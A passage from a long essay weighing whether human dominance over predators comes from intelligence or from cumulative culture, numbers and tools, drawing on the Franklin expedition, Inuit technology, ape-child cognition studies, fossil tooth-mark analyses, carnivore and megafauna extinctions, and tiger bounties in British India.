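A ring of people also works only if nobody runs. *Dr. Livingstone's Fight with a Lion*, a medical note from 1874, describes how the explorer David Livingstone led African villagers in surrounding several lions on a wooded hill. When the lions charged, the villagers gave way and the animals escaped. On the way home, Livingstone and two of his men met one of the lions. By his own account, he fired both barrels of his gun into it, and it broke his arm while he was reloading. The note attributes the escape to the villagers' lack of courage, but they may never have hunted lions this way before. Young Maasai warriors learn the method from older men who have used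 it.

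## Knowledge learned from other people

A young Maasai warrior inherits both the spear and the method of hunting lions with it. Researchers call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that people improve over generations until no one could have invented them alone.

Knowledge learned from other people also separates Einstein from the experienced local hunter in Gloor's lion example. In Baumann's exchange, Gloor explained the difference by saying that in an environment with few tools, abilities suited to that environment matter more than general intelligence. But nobody is born knowing how to protect people from lions. Einstein would presumably have learned it if he had grown up in the hunter's family, and the hunter would have been just as helpless as Einstein after a childhood in a German city.

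The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that most human success over nature comes from knowledge learned from other people. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is nearly clever enough to discover alone how to live in even one habitat. They are answering psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that people succeed because they can reason about cause and effect, and so can invent tools, traps and weapons as they need them. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they don't think this is enough to explain human success.

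### What a seal hunter has to know

Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who hunted seals at their breathing holes in winter. The hunter needed snow on the ice so that the seal wouldn't hear his footsteps. He broke the icy cover of a hole with the butt of his harpoon, smelled the inside to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a long curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole again, left a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck. The harpoon's detachable head was tied to a line, which he held until the seal tired.

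To hunt caribou, a stranger to the Arctic would need a powerful bow, but would have only driftwood, horn and antler to make it from. A thick, short bow made of these tends to break. The Inuit therefore made their bows thin and wide, curved them backwards, and lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches. A clever stranger might think of one of these tricks, but to survive the first winter he would need most of them, along with the right clothes, lamp and snow house.

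### How knowledge builds up

In evolutionary models, a species that copies does not necessarily do better, even though copying usually takes less effort than finding something out. When few individuals copy, those who do have an advantage because they get the same knowledge with less effort. As copying spreads, more of them copy other copiers, whose knowledge may be out of date or come from a different place. Copying keeps spreading until this disadvantage cancels out the effort saved, at which point the average individual is no better off than in a population where nobody copies.

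So culture makes a population more capable only if it also improves what people know. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways it can do this. People can work out the easy things themselves and copy the hard ones. They can start from their parents' bow and make a small change, which is much easier than designing a good bow from nothing. And they can choose whom to copy. Someone who copies the shape of a bow from the best bowyer in the village and the sinew plaiting from the best hunter in the next village may end up with a better bow than either of theirs, without knowing why it is better.

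In 1824 a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer was trying to steady his kayak so that he could fire a gun from it. He tried trailing a line behind it, which did not work, so he fixed a partly submerged plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship. That did not work very well either, but younger hunters copied it. They were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to keep the kayak straight. Over the next 50 years, further small changes produced the modern kayak keel. Boyd and colleagues use the story to show how little insight an invention may need. But Reimer was experimenting deliberately, and somebody had to notice that the hidden rudders worked.

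### The Franklin expedition

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In May 1845, two Royal Navy ships under Sir John Franklin left Britain with food for three years to sail through the Northwest Passage. In September 1846, ice trapped them at least 20 km from King William Island. The following May, a party went ashore and left a note that read "All well". Franklin died in June, and the ice did not break up that summer. By April 1848, 24 of the 129 men were dead. The other 105 left the ships and headed south, dragging boats on sledges, and none of them survived.

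The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived around the island for nearly a thousand years. Boyd and colleagues point out that the sailors were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to use that intelligence. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he brought his crew through safely.

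Disease is the most important of several other explanations for what happened to Franklin's men. In *Too far from shore*, Park and Stenton compare the expedition with six other navy expeditions to the Arctic that used much the same equipment and methods. Those expeditions lost an average of 1.67% of their men a year, not much more than the navy as a whole (1.38%). At such rates, Franklin would have lost five to seven men in three years. British sailors could evidently survive Arctic winters without living like the Inuit.

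Park and Stenton blame the place where the ships got stuck. Other expeditions wintered close to shore and hunted for fresh meat, but Franklin's men ate mostly stored food for about 21 months. Such food loses its thiamine (vitamin B1), and a lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which first makes the legs weak and painful. Nobody had discovered thiamine yet, so the ships carried no supplement for it. Park and Stenton reject lead poisoning as the main cause because sailors elsewhere also had high lead levels and the levels in Franklin's men did not rise over time.

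This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the expedition was doomed from the start. It is a weaker answer to Henrich, because ringed seals would have been near the ships, and Park and Stenton accept that the sailors could not have hunted them through their breathing holes. That one Inuit technique could have provided the fresh meat they needed. The navy's ships, stored food and lemon juice were also products of cumulative culture, so the expeditions that came home don't show what intelligence can do without it.

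The season and the number of men also made things worse. The men who walked south had guns and plenty of ammunition, but there was little to shoot at that time of year. Bayne (2020), in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, adds that most Inuit settlements in the region were small and had barely enough to survive, so they could not have fed a hundred extra men. Even skilled Inuit hunters might have gone hungry on that coast in a group of a hundred.

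The "two years" also overstates the men's opportunity to learn from others, which was small. They spent most of that time on ships out in the ice, without an interpreter, and archaeologists have found only one of their campsites on the nearby coast. It is less clear that they were too proud to learn. Cavell (2009), in *Going native in the north*, found that most British periodical writers in the early 1850s assumed that Franklin's men had adopted Inuit ways to survive, and did not think this shameful. That is only indirect evidence about the men, who left no detailed records.

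The earlier expedition of John Ross and his nephew James is a better test of what learning can do. They took a party of 23 to the same region in 1829, and James spoke the local language fluently. They bought fur clothes and large amounts of salmon from the Inuit and learned to trap animals. They did not see the Inuit again after August 1831, but lived through two more winters, the last mainly on trapped foxes and what remained of a wrecked ship's stores. Only three men died in a little over four years, or about 3% a year. This is no better than the death rate on the navy's other Arctic expeditions, but those had not had to abandon their ships and build a house out of spars and canvas.

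An Australian case involved only three men, so it avoids the problem of numbers. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded in the interior and lived mainly on nardoo, a clover-like plant that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine, and the Yandruwandha prepared the plant carefully to remove the enzyme. Burke and Wills died of malnutrition and beriberi. King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

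Friends of the ANBG's *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* is more cautious about the preparation, which removes only part of the enzyme's effect, and notes that the Yandruwandha also ate many other foods. Either way, the disease came from not knowing how to live there. Being cleverer would hardly have helped, since nardoo is filling. Wills wrote in his diary that it gave his appetite "the greatest satisfaction" while he was starving. The Yandruwandha did not know about thiamine either, but their habits protected them.

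Henrich and his colleagues picked cases of lost explorers that ended badly, so the cases can't show how often strangers manage in a new place. But they do show that people with normal human brains, good equipment from somewhere else and a year or two of trying can fail to work out what a local teenager knows.

### When a whole group forgets

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland knew their surroundings but still lost some of their most useful tools. Explorers who spent winters with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful char in local streams. An epidemic in the 1820s had apparently killed the older people who knew how to make the tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. People remembered the tools but could not recreate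 them. In about 1862, other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and reintroduced them. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

This is stronger evidence than the Franklin expedition, because these people were not trapped on a ship and had about 40 years to work out the answer. It also suggests that a small, isolated group can lose knowledge by accident. Henrich applied the idea to Tasmania, where people's tools became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia.

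In Henrich's model, N learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them fall short, and the most common result is α below the expert. But results vary, by an amount β, so a lucky or talented learner sometimes does better than the expert. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards high skill, the best learner differs from the old expert on average by

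Δ = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N).

The skill improves from one generation to the next when Δ is positive and decays when Δ is negative. A hard skill has a large α and needs a large group to sustain it. The group needs about 83 learners when α is five times β, and about 616 when α is seven times β. A group that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours can therefore lose its hardest skills and keep the easy ones, even though its members are as intelligent as before. Clarke and Heyes, discussing Henrich's later book, note that this makes culture rather fragile.

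The model assumes that every learner can find and copy the best expert. If children mostly learn from their own parents, more people on the other side of the island will help much less. Researchers also dispute whether the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that their tools were adequate for where they lived, and that people make complicated tools mainly where getting food is risky, as it is in the Arctic. The Polar Inuit clearly suffered without their kayaks and bows. It is much harder to show that the Tasmanians were worse off, so their simpler tools are weak evidence for the model. Even in Greenland, the loss of kayaks and bows may have depended more on which people died than on how many.

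### Toddlers and apes

If people's main advantage is learning from each other, we would expect human children to be especially good at it before they are much good at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward when its container moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. The others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an experimenter had shown them.

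| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Understanding hints about where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children have special skills for learning from others and communicating with them, and use these to acquire everything else, rather than simply having more general intelligence than apes. Greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task.

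The demonstration task counts for a third of the overall social score but had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. In the puzzle-box experiment described earlier, chimpanzees took up a method they had seen others use, so their low score here doesn't mean they can't learn by watching.

The comparison was also unequal because the apes had to learn from another species, while the children learned from their own. The blog *Thinking as a Hobby* (2008) objects that experimenters spoke to the children, who had been using language for about a year, and guesses that they would have done much worse without words. Herrmann and colleagues found no evidence in earlier studies that apes do better on such tasks with a partner of their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so shyness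 is unlikely to explain the difference. Neither finding shows how much the talking helped.

The children also did better on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, such as judging from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that people may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to Pinker's view than to Henrich's.

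In imitation experiments, when an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. Skipping steps is more efficient with a simple box, but it is dangerous when nobody can see what a step is for. Boyd and colleagues describe women in Fiji who avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. These fish contain toxins, and the taboos reduce poisoning, but the women give quite different reasons for them. A woman who followed only the taboos she could explain might well drop the ones that protect her.

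### How long it takes to become a good hunter

In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) used about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites to estimate how hunting skill changes with age. The average hunter is at his best at 33, well after he is fully grown. But he already has 89% of his maximum skill at 18, and he does not fall below that level until after 56. The average peak age ranges from 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

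Some earlier studies had suggested that learning to hunt takes longer. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review, describes research on the Aché of Paraguay, whose ability to hunt monkeys peaked only in their forties. Among the Gidra of Papua New Guinea, people aged 35 to 45 had four times the hunting success of teenagers and young adults, regardless of size and strength. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (2026) adopts the newer view that skill rises earlier and then stays fairly level, and cites a study of the Tsimane of Bolivia, who had acquired most of their skills by age 20.

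The newer figures also have gaps. More than 60% of the records come from 147 Aché hunters. According to *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, only 7% of the observations are of people under 20, so there is little data on the years when people learn the most. Strength and knowledge of the local environment level off at about the same age as hunting skill, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to that skill.

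An 18-year-old with 89% of his maximum hunting skill has already learned from growing up among hunters. Einstein would have started without that experience. Even with the same upbringing, some hunters have only half the skill of others in their community, though Koster and colleagues could not tell whether this comes from ability, strength or motivation.

### Whether learning from others is the real cognitive advantage

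Gloor replies that a mind must be above some threshold before it can benefit from culture, and that humans are above it while lions and chimpanzees are not. The example of the lost explorers does not refute this, because Franklin's men and the Netsilik both had human brains. Comparing them shows what knowledge adds to a human brain, but not what the same knowledge would do for a chimpanzee. The apes in Herrmann's experiment had grown up in close contact with people who fed and cared for them, and they still learned little from a demonstration. Gloor thinks that chimpanzees would not get very far even in a society that did everything it could to educate them.

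On this view, Henrich has described what human intelligence is for, because an individual's intelligence includes the ability to learn from a teacher. Gloor adds that early culture would have made intelligence more valuable, because a slightly better learner could get more out of what other people already knew. Evolution would then have favoured better brains, which would have produced more culture.

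Baumann replied that the threshold may partly reflect who the tools were made for, and thinks it physically possible, though not plausible, that chimpanzees or elephants could have had suitable tools instead. Gloor questioned what it would mean to tailor a tool to a less intelligent user. People do build simple devices that animals can operate, but an animal that needs people to invent its tools will not build up a culture of its own.

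Gloor seems to be right that culture like ours requires an unusual brain. Henrich's colleagues Richerson and Boyd don't really deny it. Their 2020 paper, *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, describes the ape humans evolved from as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture. The remaining disagreement is about which ability matters. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so being good with people doesn't just come from having more general intelligence. But reading human signals well isn't enough for cumulative culture, since dogs don't have it either.

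A threshold can't explain differences between people above it, such as Einstein and the hunter. How much of what people learn should be attributed to their brains is a separate question.

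## How humans went from prey to the predator that others fear

Fossils show roughly when hominins stopped being ordinary prey, so they can help test whether intelligence was the reason. At each stage we can ask whether brains, tools or numbers had changed. Brain size is the easiest to track because skulls preserve it. Stone tools last, but wooden ones usually rot, and there is almost no evidence of how many hominins hunted or defended themselves together.

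### Leopards and *Homo habilis*

*Homo habilis* lived in eastern Africa about two million years ago. Its brain was larger than those of earlier hominins, though only about half the size of ours. Researchers long assumed that it was the first skilled toolmaker and hunter. In *Early humans and the balance of power*, Vegara-Riquelme, Baquedano and Domínguez-Rodrigo (2025) argued that leopards were still eating it.

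Researchers studied two fossils from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. OH 7, a youngster who died about 1.85 million years ago, has two small tooth pits in its lower jaw. OH 65, an adult from about 1.8 million years ago, has one in its upper jaw. The team trained image-recognition programs on hundreds of pictures of marks that known animals had left on bones, then used them to classify the pits. Domínguez-Rodrigo says in Live Science's *Leopards ate our ancient human ancestors' faces, AI analysis reveals* that the best program was right more than 90% of the time in blind tests.

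In *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency*, Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues (2025) then repeated the analysis with methods designed for small samples. They used 1,296 marks made by lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles, and kept 15% of them out of training for testing. They accept that earlier programs had lacked a separate test of this kind, so it is unclear how far the first tests relied on marks the programs had already seen. The best new program classified 85% of the test marks correctly.

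Between them, the two studies classified each pit five times. The table gives each program's first choice and the probability it assigned to that choice.

| Tooth pit | Three programs in the first study | Two combined programs in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| OH 7, first pit | Leopard 97%, leopard 100%, leopard 100% | Leopard 100%, leopard 99% |
| OH 7, second pit | Leopard 95%, leopard 99%, hyena 53% | Leopard 88%, leopard 93% |
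| OH 65 | Wolf 75%, leopard 95%, leopard 46% | Leopard 44%, leopard 53% |

The evidence for a leopard is fairly good for OH 7 but poor for OH 65, the adult. One program attributed the pit on OH 65 to a wolf, which the researchers rule out at African sites of this age, and another rated a crocodile almost as likely as a leopard (43% against 44%). Domínguez-Rodrigo and colleagues consider only results above 70% reliable, so they advise caution about OH 65, although their abstract still says the results confirm that leopards preyed on both.

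The programs can also choose only among the animals in their training pictures. Those pictures did not include sabre-toothed cats, which also lived in Africa, so "leopard" means only "more like a leopard than like the other options".

Some specialists distrust the whole method. In *Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision Is Not Yet the Answer to Taphonomic Equifinality*, Courtenay, Vanderesse and colleagues (2024) tested three published collections of images of marks on bones. They found that such programs do worse on new images than earlier papers had suggested, and that the quality of all three collections was far from ideal. In *Reassessing Deep Learning (and Meta-Learning) Computer Vision as an efficient method*, Domínguez-Rodrigo's team objected that the critics had shrunk training sets that were already small. But the team accepts that the method may be unreliable for marks altered by a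 long time in the ground.

Even if we knew that a leopard had marked OH 7's jaw, that would not prove it killed the youngster. To reach the inside of the jaw, the animal had to remove the tongue and a lot of flesh, so it was eating and not just biting. Domínguez-Rodrigo argues that leopards eat only flesh and would have found little left on such a small body after another predator had fed. That makes it likely that the leopard fed first, but it could have found the youngster already dead.

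Two individuals can't show how often this happened either. Leopards eat chimpanzees and still sometimes eat people, so a couple of gnawed jaws would not be surprising in a species at almost any level of dominance. Crocodiles were probably a danger too. *A New Horned Crocodile from the Plio-Pleistocene Hominid Sites at Olduvai Gorge* describes crocodile tooth marks on a foot and a lower leg from the gorge, both probably from *Homo habilis* and possibly from the same individual.

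### Who reached the meat first

Somebody at Olduvai was butchering animals as big as zebras at about the same time. Domínguez-Rodrigo, in allAfrica's *AI Reveals Which Predators Chewed Ancient Humans' Bones*, argues that the butcher was probably not *Homo habilis*, because hunters aren't usually prey. He thinks *Homo erectus*, with its larger and more modern body, is a better candidate.

Researchers have debated for decades whether these early butchers killed the animals or scavenged what lions had left. Cobo-Sánchez, Pizarro-Monzo and colleagues (2022), in *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo*, examined 35 tooth marks on bones from DS, a 1.84-million-year-old site at Olduvai. Lions eat the meat and leave most of the bone, while hyenas will chew bones that others have finished with. If lions had fed first, they should have left tooth marks on the shafts of the meaty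 limb bones. Two programs trained to tell lion tooth marks from hyena tooth marks gave different results for two of the marks, but both classified 32 of the other 33 as hyena marks.

This is not conclusive, because lions leave few marks on limb-bone shafts, as Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues point out. Hyenas could also have added their marks after both lions and hominins had eaten. Courtenay, who co-wrote the paper, later criticised the method.

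The cuts from stone tools are better evidence. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* compares the position of cuts at three Olduvai sites with cuts that researchers made with stone tools on modern carcasses, some whole and others from lion kills. Most of the tests matched the Olduvai cuts to the whole carcasses. One method put the probability of this match at 87% to 93%, but it fell to between 51% and 63% when the researchers added artificial carcasses to make the comparison more varied.

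Hominins therefore probably often reached carcasses that still had most of their meat. They may have killed the animals themselves or driven off the predators that did. At least once, they seem to have arrived after a lion, since the only lion mark in the DS sample was less than two metres from forelimb bones that had both lion tooth marks and cuts from tools.

It is harder to say which hominin used the tools. A species that leopards ate could still have been a hunter, since leopards hunt and are themselves killed by lions. Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues chose *Homo erectus* partly because complex behaviour is most likely in the most complex hominin of the time, but that assumes part of what we want to find out. Body size is a better reason to choose *H. erectus*. One *Homo habilis* skeleton from Olduvai is of an individual only about three feet tall with a body still suited to climbing, while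 a hand bone of about the same age as OH 7 seems to come from a much larger hominin.

*Homo erectus* had a bigger body and a bigger brain than *Homo habilis*, so if it was the hunter, we can't credit the brain alone. Stone tools weren't new either, since hominins had been making them for at least 700,000 years. At Nyayanga in Kenya, hominins carried them up to 13 km. Domínguez-Rodrigo says in Rice University's *Rice anthropologist among first to use AI to uncover new clues*, "The beginning of the human brain doesn't mean we mastered everything immediately."

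Hominin groups may also have grown. Cobo-Sánchez and colleagues infer this from the very large animals that hominins ate and from the much larger sites that appear after about 1.7 million years ago. This is plausible, but a small group that returned many times could also have left a large site.

### The gnawed thigh bone from Casablanca

About a million years later, hominin brains had grown to around 1,000 cubic centimetres, roughly three-quarters the size of ours, but carnivores still ate hominins. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* (Daujeard, Geraads and colleagues, 2016) describes a human thigh bone from a cave in a quarry in Casablanca, Morocco. An animal had chewed off both ends while the bone was fresh, leaving 13 pits, five scratches and two notches. Several kinds of large carnivore could have made the pits, but cats and bears usually leave more of the ends, so the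 animal was most likely a hyena. Nobody can tell whether it killed the person or found the body.

Daujeard and colleagues thought the thigh bone was about 500,000 years old, but it is probably much older. Their figure came from a human tooth, dated by measuring how much radiation the enamel had absorbed. In *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026), Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues explain that teeth from this cave contain so much uranium that the method gives only a minimum age. They instead used the Earth's magnetic field, which reversed about 773,000 years ago. Sediment preserves the direction of the field at the time it settled, and samples from the cave show the reversal taking place in the layers with the hominin fossils. It is uncertain which of two layers the thigh bone came from, but both date from around the reversal.

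In another cave of roughly the same age, half a kilometre away, hominins hunted and butchered many animals. Only one hominin turned up among the remains there, although the same kinds of carnivores lived in the area. In the cave with the thigh bone, by contrast, hominin remains are at least as common as those of zebras or warthogs. Daujeard and colleagues conclude that whether hominins were predators or prey depended "on the circumstances rather than on their abilities". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2026) took much the same view when the new date came out.

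The comparison suggests that brains and tools were not enough, because hominins in both caves made the same general kind of stone tools and presumably had similar brains. But the hominin remains in a hyena den come mostly from encounters that hominins lost, so the den would contain some even if hominins had won nine encounters out of ten. "Circumstances" also includes differences that most people would count as part of a group's abilities. For example, six people with sharpened sticks at noon differ from one person alone at night mainly in numbers and equipment.

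Larger brains did not end the danger from predators. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and they probably made the Schöningen spears and killed the Siegsdorf lion. Yet Daujeard and colleagues mention a piece of Neanderthal skull from Cova Negra in Spain with two holes spaced like a leopard's canine teeth.

### Carnivores that died out as brains grew

Extinctions are better evidence of which species was becoming dominant than a gnawed bone, which records what happened to only one individual. Four million years ago, eastern Africa had many more kinds of large carnivores than it has today, including bears, sabre-toothed cats and giant relatives of otters and civets. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) investigated why most of them disappeared.

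The researchers used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species, only nine of which still live in the region. They divided the species at 21 kg because carnivores above about that weight rely on a few large kills, while smaller ones live on many small animals. A species' last known fossil is nearly always older than its last living member, so they used a statistical program that estimates both how often fossils survive and how often species died out.

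They then tested whether the extinction rate followed something else that changed over time. In the simplest version of the model,

extinction rate at time t = a + b × X(t),

where X is average hominin brain size, temperature, rainfall, forest cover or the yearly shortage of water. If b is close to zero, X makes no difference. Faurby and colleagues compared these models with each other and with models in which the rate simply jumped at some date, for no stated reason.

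For small carnivores, no model fitted better than a constant extinction rate. For large carnivores, the rate rose sharply, and two models described the rise best, one linking it to the growth of hominin brains and the other to the loss of forest cover. Both fitted better than models with unexplained jumps in the rate, and far better than models based on temperature or rainfall. Water shortage had no support either.

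Brains grew and forests shrank at about the same time, and each change accounts for 87% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87). We can't tell from the fossils alone which of them mattered. Anything else that rose steadily over those four million years, such as skill at making tools, would probably have fitted quite well too.

#### Using living carnivores to choose

Faurby and colleagues used data from modern Africa to choose between forests and hominins as the explanation. They divided the continent into squares of about 9,000 square kilometres and calculated the share of carnivore species in each square that weigh more than 21 kg. The share was lower in wetter places and in places with a larger human footprint, a measure that combines factors such as farmland, roads and population. Temperature made almost no difference. Forest cover had a small effect, which was negative in an ordinary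 regression and positive in one that accounted for the similarity of neighbouring squares.

The researchers then used these modern patterns to predict how changes in rainfall, temperature and forest cover over four million years would have affected the share of large carnivores. The share should have stayed almost constant, but it fell steadily.

Forests also shrank in North America, but large species' share of the continent's carnivores rose from 34–37% in the Pliocene and just before it to 42–43% in the Pleistocene, which began about 2.6 million years ago. If losing forest were bad for large carnivores in general, their share should have fallen there too.

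This is reasonable evidence against forest loss as the main cause, but the modern map includes only species that survived. If the shrinking forests had already killed off the large carnivores that needed trees, we would expect the survivors to depend little on forest cover.

The map also provides hardly any evidence about brains. Everyone in modern Africa has a modern human brain, so brain size can't explain why some squares have fewer large carnivores than others. The squares differ instead in how many people live there and what those people do. Even the effect of these differences fell by about two-thirds, from 0.29 to 0.09 on a standardised scale, when the analysis allowed for similarities between neighbouring squares.

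#### Brains, tools or population

If hominins did harm large carnivores, they could have done it by hunting the same prey, by scavenging, or by driving carnivores off their kills. Hunting large prey takes tools or the ability to run long distances, so Faurby and colleagues tested models in which brain size began to matter only after some date, which might have been when stone tools appeared (perhaps 3.3 million years ago) or when hominins became good long-distance runners (about two million years ago). The models without a starting date did better, so the researchers concluded that scavenging and stealing kills came first. Kortlandt, who ran the experiments with stuffed leopards, had suggested that early hominins defended themselves with thorny branches. Faurby and colleagues think these branches might have been enough to make a carnivore abandon a half-eaten carcass.

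Faurby and colleagues describe the support for this idea as only moderate. Hominin brains were not much larger than a chimpanzee's for the first part of the period, so models with and without a starting date make much the same predictions for those years. Thorny branches also don't leave fossils. Evidence that hominins got whole carcasses at Olduvai doesn't contradict the idea, because those sites date from the second half of the period, when Faurby and colleagues also expect more hunting.

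The number of hominins is at least as plausible an explanation as food theft. Animals that eat both plants and meat usually live at much higher densities than pure carnivores. American black bears get most of their calories from plants, but in some regions they are the most important mammal predators. Similarly, hominins could have taken a lot of meat in total even if each of them ate little. Faurby and colleagues suggest that intelligence and tools reduced hominin deaths from predators, which let the population grow.

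In that case, brain size would partly be a proxy for population size, though intelligence could still have helped the population grow. Separating the effects of intelligence and population size would require independent records of hominin population and tools over the same four million years. Researchers could perhaps score the tools, but nobody has a good record of the population.

Some palaeontologists doubt that hominins had any effect this early. Faith and colleagues argued in 2018 that the largest African herbivores were already declining for environmental reasons, which might also explain why the sabre-toothed cats died out. Faurby and colleagues reply that sabre-toothed cats did not specialise in the largest herbivores, because their body shape and chemical traces in their remains suggest that they ate medium-sized prey. *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo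 sapiens* (2020), by Faith and other palaeontologists, reviewed the wider debate and found the evidence for early hominin-driven extinctions in Africa unconvincing. Hominins may have helped to remove Africa's large carnivores, but it seems nobody has shown that they did it by being cleverer.

### The loss of the largest animals

The evidence that people were responsible is much stronger for the later extinctions that Gloor had in mind. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, most of the largest land animals outside Africa died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and giant marsupials. In their review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning and colleagues (2024) counted 57 species of plant-eaters weighing at least a tonne that were alive at the start of this period, of which 11 survive.

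The geography of large-animal extinctions suggests that humans caused them. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside hominins for millions of years, lost the fewest, while the Americas and Australia, where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, lost the most. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom et al., 2014) compared losses of mammals of 10 kg or more country by country. The history of hominin settlement predicted the losses well, whereas climate change had at most a weak link to them, and only in Eurasia.

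The end of the ice age would have changed the climate on both the American mainland and the Caribbean islands. But ground sloths survived on the islands for several thousand years after they had vanished from the mainland, until around the time people arrived.

Hunters also did not need to kill many animals to wipe out a large species, because large species breed slowly. If a population of 100,000 would grow by 3% a year without hunting, and hunters kill 5% a year, it shrinks by 2% a year. It halves in about 34 years, and almost nothing is left after 570. An archaeologist would have trouble distinguishing this decline from a sudden one. The example slightly overstates the case for hunting over climate as the cause of extinction, since real hunters would probably switch to other prey as the animals became hard to find.

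The case that climate caused the extinction of large mammals is strongest in North America, where many disappeared at the end of the last ice age, when people were spreading but temperatures were also changing fast. Direct evidence of hunting is scarce. In 2002 the archaeologists Grayson and Meltzer examined 76 sites where people might have killed now-extinct mammals and found good evidence at only 14. All 14 involved mammoths or mastodons, although about 35 genera of mammals had disappeared from the continent.

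In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines in North America*, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period to roughly estimate how many people and animals were alive. They found that animal numbers followed temperature, not human numbers. But the number of dates also depends on which bones survived and which ones researchers chose to test.

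Svenning and colleagues consider all this and still hold people mainly responsible. One good reason is that most of these species, or their close ancestors, had already survived several earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. Climate may well have weakened some populations before hunters wiped them out, and in North America nobody can yet say how much each contributed. But climate is a poor explanation for the whole pattern across continents and islands.

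Larger brains can't explain the timing of the extinctions. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old, and those people's brains were about as large as ours. Most of the extinctions came more than a quarter of a million years later. By then people had better weapons, warm clothing and boats, and they lived on more continents. Brains may also have changed in some way that doesn't affect their size, but the changes we can observe are in tools, numbers and territory.

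Mammals in Australia and the Americas may also have been easier to hunt because they had never seen a person before and did not know to run. In Africa, mammals' ancestors had lived with hominins through every stage of hominin development.

### Bounties on tigers

Once people had guns and governments, they killed predators in large numbers. Officials in British India paid rewards for dead tigers and other dangerous animals. Using official records, the historian Mahesh Rangarajan found that hunters killed more than 80,000 tigers, 150,000 leopards and 200,000 wolves between 1875 and 1925. The true numbers may be higher, because not everyone who shot a tiger claimed a reward.

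That is about 1,600 tigers a year. Tigers were meanwhile killing about 900 people a year, according to official figures for 1876 to 1912. The two death tolls were nearly even, but British India had more than 200 million people and at most some tens of thousands of tigers. The human population could still grow despite these deaths, while tigers could not reproduce fast enough to replace their losses. A 1972 count found 1,827 tigers in all of India. The government then protected the survivors, and recent official estimates are above 3,600. Human dominance over tigers is now fairly complete, because their survival depends on people deciding not to kill them.

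The people who shot the tigers in India had better guns and more farmland to defend than their ancestors, but they were no more intelligent. They also had a state that could collect taxes in one place and spend them on bounties for tigers killed in another. A bounty, like a Maasai warrior's lion name, gives an individual a reason to take the risk.

### How fast people kill adult carnivores

Darimont and colleagues (2015), in *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, compared people with other predators around the world, using 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that hunters, fishers or wild predators kill each year. On land, people and other predators killed plant-eaters at similar rates, but people killed large carnivores at about nine times the rate other predators did.

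The rate at which people kill adult lions, wolves and bears looks high partly because hardly anything else kills them. Even so, a population of large carnivores can't withstand many extra deaths. Wild predators tend to kill the young, as we saw with leopards and lion cubs, whereas people with guns often kill healthy adults that would have bred. A rifle also removes most of the risk of injury that usually comes with attacking an adult carnivore.

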